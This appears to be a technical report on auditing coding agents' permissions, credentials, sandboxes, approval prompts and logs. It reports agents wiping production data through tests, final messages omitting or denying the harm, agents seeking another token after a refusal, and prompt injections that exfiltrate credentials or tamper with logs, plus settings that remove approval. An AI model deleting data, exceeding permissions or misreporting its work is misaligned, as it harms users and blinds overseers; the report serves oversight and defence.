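Changing the applications' defaults would help much more than displaying the servers' questions. Yao and colleagues paired each sampled destructive tool with each of the 25 applications, and in 60.7% of pairs the tool could run with no enforced approval. If every application displayed servers' questions, the figure would fall only to 56.7%. If every application required approval by default for all tools except those labelled read-only or non-destructive, it would fall to 5.4%. But users would also get many more unnecessary prompts. For tools that the program had flagged but that turned out not to be destructive, the share of pairs with a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

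These figures count every application equally, however many people use it, and leave out closed-source products. Adding seven closed-source products, including Claude Code and Cursor, lowers the 60.7% figure to 47.5%.

### Approval modes and the settings that remove approval

Claude Code has a mode that sets the general level of caution, and rules that allow, deny or require a prompt for particular tools. Anthropic documents the order in which it applies them. Roughly, these are the results for a call that no "deny" or "ask" rule covers:

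| Mode | What happens |
|---|---|
| `default` | The call runs if an allow rule matches; otherwise Claude Code usually asks |
| `acceptEdits` | As in `default`, but file edits run without a prompt |
| `auto` | A classifier replaces the routine prompts |
| `dontAsk` | The call runs if an allow rule matches; otherwise Claude Code refuses it |
| `bypassPermissions` | The call runs, with a few exceptions |

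Claude Code's `dontAsk` mode refuses calls that would otherwise need a person's approval, although its name sounds permissive. `bypassPermissions` removes almost all approval prompts, even for changes to Claude Code's own settings folder. Anthropic recommends it only in isolated environments, such as containers, where the agent can't cause damage. Deny rules still apply in this mode, and Claude Code still prompts before certain deletions of critical folders unless somebody has turned that prompt off. A company can block the mode with `disableBypassPermissionsMode`, preferably in centrally managed settings that developers can't override.

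A broad allow rule can have much the same effect. `Bash(*)` matches every shell command, so an agent can be in the cautious `default` mode and still run almost any command without asking for approval. Hooks, which are scripts that the harness runs before a tool call, can also approve calls. A reviewer who checks only the mode will miss these rules and hooks.

The same settings can also work differently when no user is present. In tests by Yao and colleagues, Codex CLI refused to delete a note in a run without a user because no one could approve the call. Crush, another coding agent, asks for approval during interactive use but approves calls automatically in non-interactive runs. The reviewer therefore needs to know how the company starts the agent, for example from a developer's terminal or on a nightly schedule.

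### Filters and sandboxes

A deny list is weak protection because filters on shell commands check only the text of the command. An allow list is usually stronger, but it still can't show what an approved program will do. Even a seemingly harmless rule, such as one that lets an agent run a project's tests, can allow destructive actions. In the replication of the Replit incident, the tests themselves deleted the production records.

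Modes and rules determine whether Claude Code asks before an action, while a sandbox determines what the action can reach once it runs, as Anthropic explains. A reviewer should check both. Zhong and colleagues compared them in six coding agents:

| Agent | Built-in file tools outside the project | Default rules for shell commands | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Ask | About 150 | Optional |
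| Codex CLI | Ask to read, refuse to write | 120 | On, with fallback |
| OpenCode | Ask | 10 | None |
| Gemini CLI | Refuse | 75 | Optional |
| Cursor | Allow | None | On, with fallback |
| VS Code Copilot | Refuse | 122 | Optional |

"Fallback" means that if a command fails inside the sandbox, the harness offers to run it again outside, so "Sandbox: on" in a settings file doesn't prove that every command stayed inside. Sandboxes also block legitimate work, such as builds that need files elsewhere on the machine, and repeated offers to run commands outside the sandbox lead some users to turn it off.

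Even if no command can escape a sandbox, an agent inside it can still delete any project file it can write to and leak a credential shared with the sandbox.

### Credentials the agent can reach

A settings file lists the credentials that somebody gave the agent. To find the others, a reviewer has to look at the machine, starting with these places:

- **Environment files and variables.** The project folder may contain a file of passwords called `.env`, and the developer's variables may hold others.
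- **Saved sign-ins.** A browser profile may still be signed in to an administrator's page, like the sign-in that agents used in the replication of the Medicare incident.
- **Cloud profiles.** AWS's command-line program can keep several named sets of credentials in a developer's home folder. If a command doesn't name one and nothing else supplies credentials, the program uses the profile called `default`. An agent can therefore act on production without the word "production" appearing in its settings or its command.
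- **SSH keys.** These files let their holder sign in to other computers, often including servers.

The reviewer can tell which accounts to look up in the cloud settings from file names, variable names and profile names, without seeing the secrets.

Claude Code's `blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories` setting makes it ask before reading files outside the project. According to Anthropic, the setting applies even in `bypassPermissions` mode. But it covers only the shell commands that Claude Code recognises as reading files, so it has some of the weaknesses of a text filter. It also doesn't protect a `.env` file inside the project.

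Wang and colleagues recommend giving the agent no access to production credentials. A company can do this by running the agent under a separate user account or in a container that doesn't include the developer's home folder.

### Tools that change after approval

After a user approves a tool, the server's owner can rewrite its description, add an argument or replace the code behind it without changing its name. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) points out that extensions inherit the agent's privileges, so an update can misuse whatever access the agent already has.

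The protocol doesn't ensure that anyone notices when a tool list changes. Under the July 2026 specification, a server may notify a client of a change only if the client has requested such notices. Clients may also keep a copy of the list for a period that the server suggests, so a user could be looking at an old description.

A harness can detect many of these changes by tying the approval to a fingerprint. A hash function H turns a text of any length into a short code that almost certainly changes if the text does. When the user approves a tool, the harness stores

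F = H(server, name, description, arguments, labels)

Before each later call, the harness computes F again from the server's current tool list. If the codes match, the approval stands. Otherwise, the harness blocks the call and shows the user what changed. The fingerprint includes the server because two servers can offer tools with the same name. It also includes the labels because changing `destructiveHint` from true to false could remove the prompt in an application such as Codex CLI.

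*OpenAgenet* (2026), a proposal for a network of agents, includes a similar record. Each tool's entry would list its server, package version and content fingerprint. The network would store the server's description of itself separately from the network's proof of what the server published.

Fingerprints probably wouldn't cause many interruptions. Afsar cites a study by Bharti that tracked the MCP registry for 89 days and found that only 8.6% of servers rewrote their descriptions. Those descriptions covered whole servers, though, and descriptions of individual tools may change more often.

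The fingerprint covers what the server publishes about a tool, not the code that runs. If the owner of a remote server changes the code but not the description, F stays the same. If the server runs on the company's own machine, the company can also pin the package version and check a hash of its files. It can't do this for a remote server, so the credential's permissions matter even more there.

### An example configuration

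A developer called Dana has set up an agent to repair failed data imports in a staging database. The format below is invented, but many harnesses have similar settings.

```text
 1  task: repair failed imports in staging
 2  working_directory: /home/dana/imports
 3  colour_theme: dark
 4  approval_mode: ask
 5  allow_without_asking: shell(*)
 6  never_allow: shell(rm *)
 7  sandbox: off
 8  pass_environment_variables: all
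 9  cloud_profile: default
10  server: tickets
11    tools: read_ticket
12    version: 2.4.1
13  server: database
14    address: https://tools.example.com
15    tools: run_sql
16    credential: IMPORTS_TOKEN
17    trust_labels: yes
18    recheck_tools_after_approval: no
```

| Line | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless | It restricts nothing, but the reviewer needs it to judge which permissions are excessive |
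| 2 | Harmless | The folder is specific, though the reviewer should check it for secrets |
| 3 | Harmless | It affects only the display |
| 4 | Harmless | Asking is the cautious choice, but line 5 cancels it for the shell |
| 5 | Risk | Every shell command runs without approval unless line 6 matches it |
| 6 | Harmless | It blocks one wording of a deletion, so it offers little protection |
| 7 | Risk | Commands can reach everything that Dana's account can |
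| 8 | Risk | The agent receives every password and token in Dana's variables |
| 9 | Needs the cloud settings | The name doesn't reveal what the profile can do |
| 10–11 | Harmless | The tool is narrow and only reads tickets, if its code matches its name |
| 12 | Harmless | A fixed version makes unnoticed changes less likely |
| 13 | Harmless | It is only a name |
| 14 | Risk, if an outsider runs the server | The owner can change the code at any time |
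| 15 | Needs the cloud settings | The tool is open-ended, so its power depends on line 16 |
| 16 | Needs the cloud settings | The token may be able to read one staging table or delete every database |
| 17 | Risk | A wrong label could remove the approval prompt for `run_sql` |
| 18 | Risk | Dana's approval will still apply if the tool changes |

Lines 5, 7 and 9 are worse together than any of them alone, because together they let the agent run a cloud command with Dana's default profile, outside any sandbox and without asking her. The reviewer has to look up that profile to see what the agent could delete. If the profile can only read staging data, a mistaken command that uses it can't delete anything in the cloud, but if it is Dana's administrator role, the agent can delete the production database, which the file never mentions.

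## What logs reveal and what they miss

Dana's settings and cloud policies show what her agent could do, but a reviewer needs records of its runs to find out what it did. The harness may keep a tool-call log with the agent's calls, their arguments and their results. The system the agent acted on, such as a database or a cloud service, may keep an audit log of who did what to which resource. The agent also gives its own account, in its final message or when somebody questions it later.

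### One deletion in three records

In the replication of the Replit incident by Wang and colleagues, nobody types a delete command. The agent wipes the production records by running the project's tests to check its fix to the search feature. If this happened at a company whose database logged every statement, the records might look like this (the entries are invented):

| Record | Possible contents | What it answers | What is missing |
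|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-call log | The user's request; the command `make test`; the result "all tests passed" | What the user asked for and what the agent called | Any sign of a deletion |
| Database's audit log | 14:32:07, account `app`, dropped and recreated the table `executives` in production | What changed, when and under which identity | The request, and whether a person or an agent was behind it |
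| Agent's account | "I fixed the search, and all the tests pass." | What the agent reports having done | The lost records |

All three records could be accurate, since the search works and the tests pass. But the agent's message doesn't mention the loss, and the tool-call log shows what looks like a routine test run. To explain the deletion, a reviewer has to match the test run in that log with the dropped table in the other.

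The tool-call log misses the deletion because the harness records the command but not what the programs it runs do. To capture such effects in their experiments, Pirch and colleagues attached probes to the operating system that recorded events such as file writes and network connections. They also had to follow every process and container the agent started, or they would have missed some of its actions. Such probes would probably have shown the tests connecting to the production database, but not which rows the tests deleted.

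The cloud provider's audit log could miss the deletion too. CloudTrail, AWS's audit log service, records activity that goes through AWS's website, command-line program and programming interfaces, according to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history*. Tests that send SQL over an ordinary database connection use none of these, so the database has to keep its own log.

### Why the agent's account is weak evidence

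In Wang and colleagues' tests, the final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash (57%) and in 18 of 49 with GPT-5.6-luna (37%). An omission may be unintentional, because an agent that didn't notice which database the tests used wouldn't know there was harm to report. Either way, a reviewer can't learn about the harm from the message.

A final message that mentions no harm is therefore only slightly reassuring. Suppose an agent causes harm in 1% of its sessions, omits or denies it as often as Gemini did, and never reports harm that didn't happen. In 10,000 sessions, there will be 100 harmful ones, of which 57 end with a clean message. All 9,900 harmless sessions will also end with one. The chance of harm after a clean message is

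57 ÷ (57 + 9,900) = 0.57%

That is a little over half of the original 1%.

The agent's text before the harm was also a poor warning. Wang and colleagues had another model examine 164 harmful sessions of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In 64 of them, a tool result had shown the hazard before the agent acted, for example in a list of empty placeholder files. The agent never named the hazard, although in 15 sessions it quoted the evidence without treating it as a risk. A monitor would have found no doubts in the agent's text, but could have found evidence of the hazard in the tool results of 39% of the sessions.

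An agent's admission is still worth checking, because it can lead a reviewer to the right entries in the other two logs.

### Fields in a useful record

Surapani and colleagues list the information that a log should hold about each call. This table adapts their list and adds the last two rows:

| Field | Why a reviewer needs it |
|---|---|
| The user's request | To judge whether the call served the task |
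| The chain of identities, from the person to the agent and any sub-agent | To find out whose authority the agent used |
| The permissions in force and when they expire | Somebody may have changed the role since |
| The tool and its arguments, without secrets | To see what the agent tried to do |
| The result | To see what the agent learned before its next call |
| The decision to allow or refuse the call, and the rule behind it | To tell a person's approval from an automatic one |
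| The sources that influenced the call | To tell a user's request from a stranger's email |
| A session identifier | To find matching entries in other logs |
| The versions of the model and harness | To test an explanation by running the task again |

Wang and colleagues found that public reports seldom include the model's version or its standing instructions. Of the 51 replications that failed at first on their five main models, 11 needed a product detail that the report had left out. A company that records such details can test its explanation of an incident.

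Surapani and colleagues illustrate several of the fields with an invented example. A user asks an assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one calendar invitation contains a line asking for the user's salary details to be sent to an outside address. The agent tries to look up the salary and then email it. A program outside the model blocks both calls, because the user delegated only reading the calendar and the request came from an untrusted invitation. The log entry records the operation, the arguments with sensitive parts removed, the rule that applied, the untrusted source and the decision to block. It also links to the user's session, so the user can review the decision. If the entry omitted the source, a reviewer would see that the agent tried to email a salary but not that the invitation had prompted it.

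Sources also take the most storage to record, since an agent may read thousands of documents in one job. Surapani and colleagues suggest keeping full detail for high-risk actions and a summary for the rest. That would save a lot of storage, but somebody has to decide in advance which actions are high-risk, and they probably would not have included `make test`.

A detailed log can itself cause a leak. If an agent reads a customer table, the tool-call log may contain a copy. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a companion report to the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, cite Google's advice to secure logs separately because they can hold sensitive arguments and user input. The company also has to decide who may read the log, and it should remove passwords before storing entries.

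### Joining the logs

A session identifier lets a reviewer find the same run in several logs. The harness gives each run an identifier, writes it in the tool-call log and attaches it to the agent's requests.

Google's storage service supports this. As Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs with Cloud Storage* explains, a program can attach up to four custom labels to a request, and the service copies them into the audit log. Google's published example entry has one label for a job and another for a user. The entry below uses the same structure for labels, with invented values and some other standard fields:

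```text
timestamp: "2026-11-12T14:32:07Z"
protoPayload:
  authenticationInfo:
    principalEmail: "imports-agent@example.com"
  methodName: "storage.objects.delete"
  resourceName: "example-imports/october.csv"
  metadata:
    audit_context:
      audit_info:
        x-goog-custom-audit-session: "run-4821"
        x-goog-custom-audit-user: "dana"
```

The entry shows that the account `imports-agent` deleted `october.csv`. The reviewer can search the tool-call log for `run-4821` to find Dana's request and the command that led to the deletion. Without the identifier, they would have to match entries by time, which is unreliable if several agents use the same account at once.

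The identity is more trustworthy than the labels, because Google checks the credential behind `principalEmail`, but whoever sends the request writes the labels. An agent with a shell could send a request with no labels, or with a colleague's name in them. If every normal request from the agent's account has a session identifier, a request without one is a reason to investigate.

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what programs do, can link the steps of a job across many systems. It gives the job a trace identifier, which each program records with its own steps and passes on. Google Cloud offers OpenTelemetry tracing on its MCP servers alongside audit logs. OpenTelemetry also has conventions for naming the fields that describe an agent's tool calls. In 2025 the project still marked these conventions as in development, so the names could change. A company that combines logs from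 two harnesses should check which version of the conventions each one follows.

### Telling an agent from a person

Suppose five colleagues and an agent share a service account called `deploy-bot`, and one of them deletes a storage bucket. The audit log records the name `deploy-bot` and the office's network address. Nobody can tell from the log which of the six did it, because the cloud service never received anything that would distinguish them.

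Google Cloud's audit log records calls to Google's MCP servers under a service name that ends in `/mcp`, which makes them easy to separate from commands that a person typed. But an agent with a shell can type the same commands as a person, and the service name won't distinguish between them.

Even when an agent has its own account, logs may not show who asked it to act. In Amazon Bedrock Agents, a hosted service from AWS, a reviewer can trace every call to the agent's role but not to the person who made the request, according to Surapani and colleagues. They call this an "attribution gap", and cite a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the identity-software company Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. Surapani and colleagues go too far in inferring that accountability may be absent in about three-quarters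 of deployments, because an organisation that could trace actions in nine environments out of ten would still fall outside the 28%.

Bengio and colleagues describe growing agreement that an agent should act "on behalf of" a user, with a credential that identifies both, instead of acting as the user. Parts of this already exist. Google's agent platform can give each agent an identity tied to the environment it runs in, and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its web requests so that websites can recognise them. Agents that exist for only a few minutes are harder to identify because giving each one a permanent account would be impractical. They need short-lived credentials, and the company has to keep a record of which agent and user each credential belonged to, even after the agent is gone.

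Even a signed record may not show what the user intended. If Dana signs a request to "clean up the staging database", the signature can prove that her key authorised the task, but not that she wanted the agent to delete the whole database.

### What cloud services don't log by default

Both AWS and Google Cloud automatically log changes to the settings of a resource, but mostly leave out operations on its contents. These are the defaults for some actions that matter for agents, according to AWS's *Logging data events*, AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events* and Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview*:

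| Action | AWS | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a storage bucket | On | On |
| Change the policy on a bucket | On | On |
| Read a file in a bucket | Off | Off |
| Delete a file in a bucket | Off | Off |
| Use the provider's own agent tools | Off for Bedrock agents | Off for Google's MCP servers |

These defaults can badly mislead a reviewer. Suppose the report-reading agent with the `s3:*` policy deletes every sales report and then deletes the empty bucket. The default AWS log will show that the agent deleted a bucket, but not that the bucket had held any reports. A reviewer could easily conclude that the agent had deleted an unused bucket.

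The providers don't log these events by default because there can be a very large number of them, and logging them may cost customers more. On AWS, a company can reduce the cost by logging only certain operations, such as deletions. If an agent then deletes many files with one request, AWS records the request and, unless the company excludes them, a separate event for each file. The company has to turn on logging before an incident, because turning it on afterward won't recover earlier events.

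Even with every option on, Google's storage logs also omit changes made by lifecycle rules, which can delete files automatically once they reach a certain age. An agent could set a rule that deletes everything more than a day old, and the log would include the change to the bucket's settings but none of the deletions that followed. A reviewer should therefore treat a new lifecycle rule as a possible mass deletion.

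AWS keeps its default record for 90 days. To keep events longer, a company has to set up its own store before they expire. Google Cloud customers can also keep audit logs longer by sending copies to other storage.

An empty log search doesn't prove that nothing happened. The record may have expired, or the company may never have turned on that kind of logging. A search of AWS's default record also covers only one account and one region at a time. On Google Cloud, the ordinary Logs Viewer role doesn't give access to the default store of logs for file reads and deletions, so a reviewer needs a more powerful role.

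### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

A tool-call log is often a file on the machine where the agent runs. If the agent can write to that file, it can change the evidence by mistake or on an attacker's instruction. For example, an agent asked to free up disk space might delete the log.

Pirch and colleagues sent four general-purpose agents messages telling them to tamper with their own logs. The attacks worked on OpenClaw, IronClaw and NemoClaw, but not on Nanobot. IronClaw's developers had made security a main goal, and NemoClaw runs the whole agent inside a sandbox, but neither measure was enough to protect the log. The researchers made up to three attempts at each attack. They mostly used the recommended settings, so a careful administrator might protect the log better.

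The harness should be able to add entries to the log, and the agent's tools should have no access to it. Many operating systems can make a file append-only, which prevents changes to existing entries. It is safer still to send each entry immediately to a separate account that none of the agent's credentials can reach.

A hash chain helps a reviewer detect changes. For each entry e, the harness calculates a code that also depends on the previous code:

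hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

If somebody edits entry 50, code 50 and every code after it will no longer match. But someone who can rewrite the whole file can recalculate all the codes, and someone who removes the last ten entries leaves a shorter chain that looks valid. The company therefore has to keep the latest code somewhere the agent can't reach. The chain also can't reveal an action that the harness never logged, such as the deletion that `make test` triggered.

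Cloud providers protect their basic audit logs better than this. AWS's 90-day record is immutable, and changes to a customer's own logging settings don't affect it. Google's log of administrative changes is always on. But an agent with enough permissions could turn off the optional logs that record when files are read or deleted.

### Warning signs

Every tool call in a harmful run can look normal on its own. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Clawed and Dangerous*, imagine a developer who asks an agent to summarise GitHub issues and update some documentation. One issue contains hidden instructions, and the agent reads the developer's AWS credentials, sends them to an outsider and deletes the project's history. The log contains only apparently legitimate tool calls, so a reviewer has to compare them with the task and with each other to recognise the problem.

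| Warning sign | Where to look | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The agent uses a delete permission for the first time | Audit log, if it covers that kind of deletion | A rare part of the job, such as removing a half-finished import |
| The agent uses a credential from an unexpected place | Tool-call log for the file it read; audit log for the identity it used | Somebody moved the credential and forgot to update the settings |
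| A service refuses a call and the agent tries a broader one | Both logs | The task really does need the broader permission |
| An agent working on staging touches production | Tool-call log for the task; audit log for the target | The two environments share a harmless resource |
| The agent changes a logging setting or lifecycle rule | Audit log | An administrator asked it to reduce storage costs |

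The PocketOS agent showed several of these signs in a single run. An alert sent when the agent started looking for another token, rather than after the deletion, might have given someone time to prevent it.

When Google Cloud refuses a read request, it may remove the caller's email address from the log unless the caller is a service account. If an agent runs under Dana's own account, some of its refused read requests could therefore be logged without an email address.

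A program can also learn an agent's usual pattern of calls and flag departures from it, as Surapani and colleagues describe. The program first needs a period of normal behaviour, which a new agent doesn't have. If the agent has been exceeding its task every day, the program will learn to treat that as normal.

### Why most alerts can be false alarms

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if harmful calls are rare. Suppose a company's agents make 200,000 calls in a month, of which 20 are harmful. A detector catches 90% of harmful calls and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It produces

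- 0.90 × 20 = 18 true alerts
- 0.01 × 199,980 ≈ 2,000 false alerts

Fewer than 1 in 100 alerts are real. Checking them all at five minutes each would take about 168 hours, or a month of full-time work. The person doing it would probably start dismissing alerts without reading them properly.

The company can reduce false alerts without a better detector. Suppose only 2,000 of the calls change anything in production, and these include all 20 harmful ones. If the company runs the detector on just those calls, false alerts fall to about 20 (0.01 × 1,980).

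| | All calls | Calls that change production |
|---|---|---|
| Calls checked | 200,000 | 2,000 |
| True alerts | 18 | 18 |
| False alerts | About 2,000 | About 20 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 0.9% | 47% |
| Time to check them | 168 hours | About 3 hours |

To get the same result on all 200,000 calls, the company would need a detector with a false alarm rate of 0.01% instead of 1%.

The false alarm rate may be higher among production changes, because harmless production changes look more like harmful ones. But even a 5% rate would produce only about 99 false alerts.

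Choosing the right 2,000 calls is harder. Searching the tool-call log for "production" would miss `make test`, so the company should select calls by matching them with changes in the audit log. It would also need a separate check for leaks, because reading a private file and sending it to a stranger changes nothing in production. If 5 of the 20 harmful calls were such leaks, reviewing only the calls matched to changes would catch 13 or 14 harmful calls instead of 18.

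## The least a reviewer must see

A reviewer who gets 40 alerts a month instead of 2,000 has time to study each one, but that doesn't help if the alert leaves out the information needed to judge the command. For example, `make test` looks the same whether a project's tests use a temporary database or wipe the production one.

### When a view is enough

Call whatever a reviewer gets to see a view. It may be an approval prompt, a log or a page of settings. A view is sufficient if no two cases that look the same in it differ in risk. With v(c) for what the reviewer sees of case c and r(c) for its risk, this means that for any two cases a and b,

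if v(a) = v(b), then r(a) = r(b)

A sufficient view is minimal if removing any item from it would break the rule. Risk here means the harm an action or permission could cause, and whether the task calls for it. It does not include how often a particular model makes mistakes.

In Wang and colleagues' reconstruction of the Replit incident, the same `make test` command is harmless with a temporary database but wipes 1,206 records with the shared production one. An approval prompt that shows only the command is identical in both cases, so it doesn't give a reviewer enough information to tell them apart.

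Neither a more careful reviewer nor a more capable model in the reviewer's place can make up for the missing item. Suppose agents at a company ask to run tests 1,000 times, and 20 of those runs would wipe production records. A reviewer who sees only the command can approve every run and lose the records 20 times, or refuse every run and block 980 harmless ones. Refusing a random share of the runs blocks, on average, 49 harmless runs for each deletion prevented, whatever the share.

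The list that follows is a proposal. However many pairs of cases have been checked, one new pair could still show that a view with everything on the list is insufficient.

### Eight items and the cases they separate

In attribute-based access control, a program decides whether to allow a request by comparing facts about it, called attributes, with a policy. Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) define the method in a National Institute of Standards and Technology guide for US federal agencies. The attributes describe the subject (who is asking), the object (the resource), the operation and, in some cases, the environment.

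Ji and colleagues based UnderspecBench, their benchmark of vague instructions, on this model. They argue that the action, the object and the environment are the minimum information needed to act safely. They hold the subject fixed as an agent that the user has authorised. Outside a benchmark, the same agent might use its own account, a developer's account or a token it found in a file, so a reviewer needs to see the subject too. The reviewer also has good reason to check the environment, since the agents in UnderspecBench took almost no account of it.

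These four attributes describe only the request. A reviewer also needs to see what else the credential allows, what happens when the command runs, whether anyone can reverse it, and whether the user asked for it, which makes eight items. In the table, "object" and "environment" are those named in the request, while "actual effect" covers everything the action changes or discloses, whether or not the request mentions it. The two cases in each row differ only in that row's item.

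| Item | Less risky case | Riskier case |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The agent deletes a test file with the token issued for the job | It uses a colleague's token that has the same permissions |
| Action | The agent reads a production table | It tries to delete the table, but a network fault stops it |
| Object | The agent deletes 5,000 rows of failed imports | It deletes 5,000 rows of customer addresses |
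| Environment | The agent takes the `orders` database offline for an hour in staging | It does the same in production |
| Effective permissions | The agent reads a report with a role that can only read reports | Its role can also delete them |
| Actual effect | `make test` recreates a table in a temporary database | `make test` wipes a production table |
| Means of recovery | The agent deletes a table that has a backup in a separate account | It deletes the only copy |
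| Instruction | The agent deletes the branch `october`, which the user named | It deletes `october` after a request to "clean up old branches" |

In the subject row, revoking the agent's own token wouldn't stop it from using the colleague's, and the audit log would name the wrong person. In the action row, nothing changed in either case, but the deletion will probably succeed next time. In the permissions row, both agents do the same harmless thing, but only one could later delete the reports by mistake.

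Anthropic's tests give direct evidence that the user's instruction belongs on the list. One version of its action classifier saw the agent's tool calls but not the user's messages. It missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. The version that the company adopted sees both, and it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, it accepted "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the code's shared history.

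The instruction also has to come from a person. When one agent hands part of a job to another, its request appears in the second agent's conversation where a user's message would be, so a reviewer who sees only that conversation will think the user authorised everything in it. Anthropic therefore checks the request at the handover, while it is still clear that it came from the first agent.

### The minimum at each stage

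A reviewer doesn't need all eight items every time. Before deployment, there is no actual effect to see, so the reviewer has to consider everything the permissions allow.

When a reviewer checks a single action before it runs, permissions matter mainly because they limit what the action can do. If the reviewer has a reliable preview of what a command will change, broad permissions don't make that command more dangerous. Without a preview, the permissions determine the worst case. For example, `make test` can't wipe the production table if the account the tests use can't write to production, whatever the tests contain.

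After a run, records replace predictions. Permissions matter again, because the reviewer wants to know whether narrower ones would have prevented the harm.

| Item | Before deployment | Before one action | After a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Every identity the agent can use, including through credentials it could find | The identity this call will use | The identity that the service recorded |
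| Action | The tools, and which of them accept free-form code | The exact call and its arguments | Every call, including failed and refused ones |
| Object | Everything within reach | The resource that the call's name or identifier refers to | Every resource that the calls named |
| Environment | Whether anything within reach is in production or open to the public | The environment of that resource | The environment of each resource |
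| Effective permissions | What each identity can do after all policies and limits | Needed only if nobody can preview the effect | What each identity could do at the time |
| Actual effect | Not yet available | A preview, or a result that the user can still discard | What changed and what left the company, from the affected systems' own records |
| Means of recovery | Where the copies are, who can restore them, and whether the agent can delete them | Who could undo this change, and how long it would take | Whether the data is back, or how long the copies will last |
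| Instruction | The job the agent is for | The user's words that cover this action | The user's words during the run |

The first column takes the most work, but it changes only when someone alters a tool, a role or a backup. Much of the second column can come from it automatically, which leaves little for a person to read. For the Replit rebuild, an adequate approval prompt might look like this (the recovery details are invented):

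```text
command:      make test
identity:     app
will change:  drops and recreates table "executives" (1,206 rows)
where:        production
undo:         last night's backup; database team; about 1 hour
user asked:   "fix the executive search"
```

The third line is the hardest to produce, because a program would have to run the tests on a copy first or trace which database they open. If it can do neither, the line should read "unknown" and the prompt should also list what the account `app` can do.

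### When the right verdict is "cannot tell"

Reviewers often see only part of this. They should then consider every case that fits what they can see. They can approve if all of those cases are acceptable and refuse if none are. If only some are, the verdict should be "cannot tell".

| Only this is available | Enough to object | Enough to approve | Cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| An approval prompt | The command sends a password file to an unknown address | The harness's own tool opens one public web page | `make test` |
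| A transcript of the run | After a refusal, the agent searched for another token | Every call used a narrow tool whose code the reviewer trusts | A script ran and printed "done" |
| A list of tools | An agent that summarises mail can also send it | Every tool reads only public data | `run_sql` with an unknown credential |

A reviewer who saw only the request that deleted PocketOS's database would have known that it would delete a volume, but not whether the volume belonged to staging or production. Looking up the volume's identifier would have shown which. A reviewer who also knew the agent's task could have rejected the request without looking anything up, because nobody had asked for a deletion.

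A transcript is better evidence for objecting to an agent's actions than for approving them. It can show that the agent tried something it shouldn't have, but a transcript that shows no problems doesn't rule out a deletion inside a script. The agent's assurances don't rule it out either. Anthropic removes the agent's messages from its classifier's input so that a claim such as "this is safe" can't lead to a bad decision.

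A verdict of "cannot tell" is useful because it identifies the missing information. The reviewer can look it up, try the command on a copy, or assume the worst if neither is possible. If a company's reviewers keep reaching this verdict about `make test`, the company should give the tests their own database so that reviewers can approve the command by reading it alone.

### What 290 reports of misused files show

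Zhong and colleagues investigated what goes wrong when people and agents can't see the effects of a command. They collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing access to files. Of these, 205 were GitHub issues, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of software flaws. The reports cover 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97) and Codex (61). They excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

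The researchers classed 158 of the 290 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as exploits, in which somebody demonstrated an attack, and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated impact. They first worked through 100 reports by hand. An agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its output.

| Source of the problem | Reports | Main forms |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 168 | Wrong action (130), instructions ignored or lost (56), prompt injection (21) |
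| Harness | 218 | Safeguards that failed (147), fixed rules that didn't suit the task (130) |
| User | 105 | Automatic approval (80), a prompt that didn't reveal the effect (31) |

The counts overlap because one report can have several causes. The harness has the highest total partly because the researchers count a safeguard that fails to stop a model's mistake as a cause alongside the mistake itself.

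Among incidents and exploits whose outcome was known, 40% caused permanent data loss (23% total and 17% partial). Another 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to reverse. The true share of permanent losses is probably lower, because people have little reason to report a loss they can quickly reverse.

Version control, which keeps earlier copies of a project's files, can undo less than many developers assume. In 42% of the incidents and exploits, the harm reached beyond the project folder, where version control usually doesn't apply. It also skips files that the developer has set it to ignore, which often include secrets and large datasets. The history is stored in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete.

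In 83% of the reports that showed when people noticed the damage, they noticed it immediately. But in 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, the agent continued as if nothing had happened.

The 31 uninformative approvals fail the sufficiency test. A prompt for `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks like an ordinary request, but a user who approves it lets the agent run whatever code is in that file. The 80 automatic approvals are a different problem, because a better prompt can't help someone who has turned prompts off. Zhong and colleagues argue that people turn prompts off because there are too many and they explain too little. This is plausible, but a count of reports can't establish it.

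### Showing effects instead of commands

To test a remedy, Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system for Linux that sits between the agent and the real files. It works like this:

1. The agent runs a command without asking. YoloFS puts every change in a holding area and leaves the real files alone.
2. The agent receives a list of the files that the command created, changed or deleted.
3. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to the state before the command.
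4. If a command tries to read something sensitive, such as a sign-in key, YoloFS pauses it and asks the user about that file. Nobody can undo a leak, so this check has to come first.
5. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and keeps or discards them. The agent can't make this decision.

The researchers then wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. For example, a program that was supposed to check code for errors also deleted source files. In three tasks, the agent could read the harmful script directly. In others, the harmful code was several scripts deep or in a compiled program.

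Without YoloFS, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in 8, without being told to look for it. Codex asked the user before running the commands outside its sandbox, but its approval prompt showed only the command, not the hidden effect.

In the other three tasks, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. One script copied the source code to a staging folder and then deleted the original. The agent noted the deletion but took it for a normal part of deployment. Knowing the actual effect isn't enough to judge an action, because the agent also had to know whether the user wanted the original deleted.

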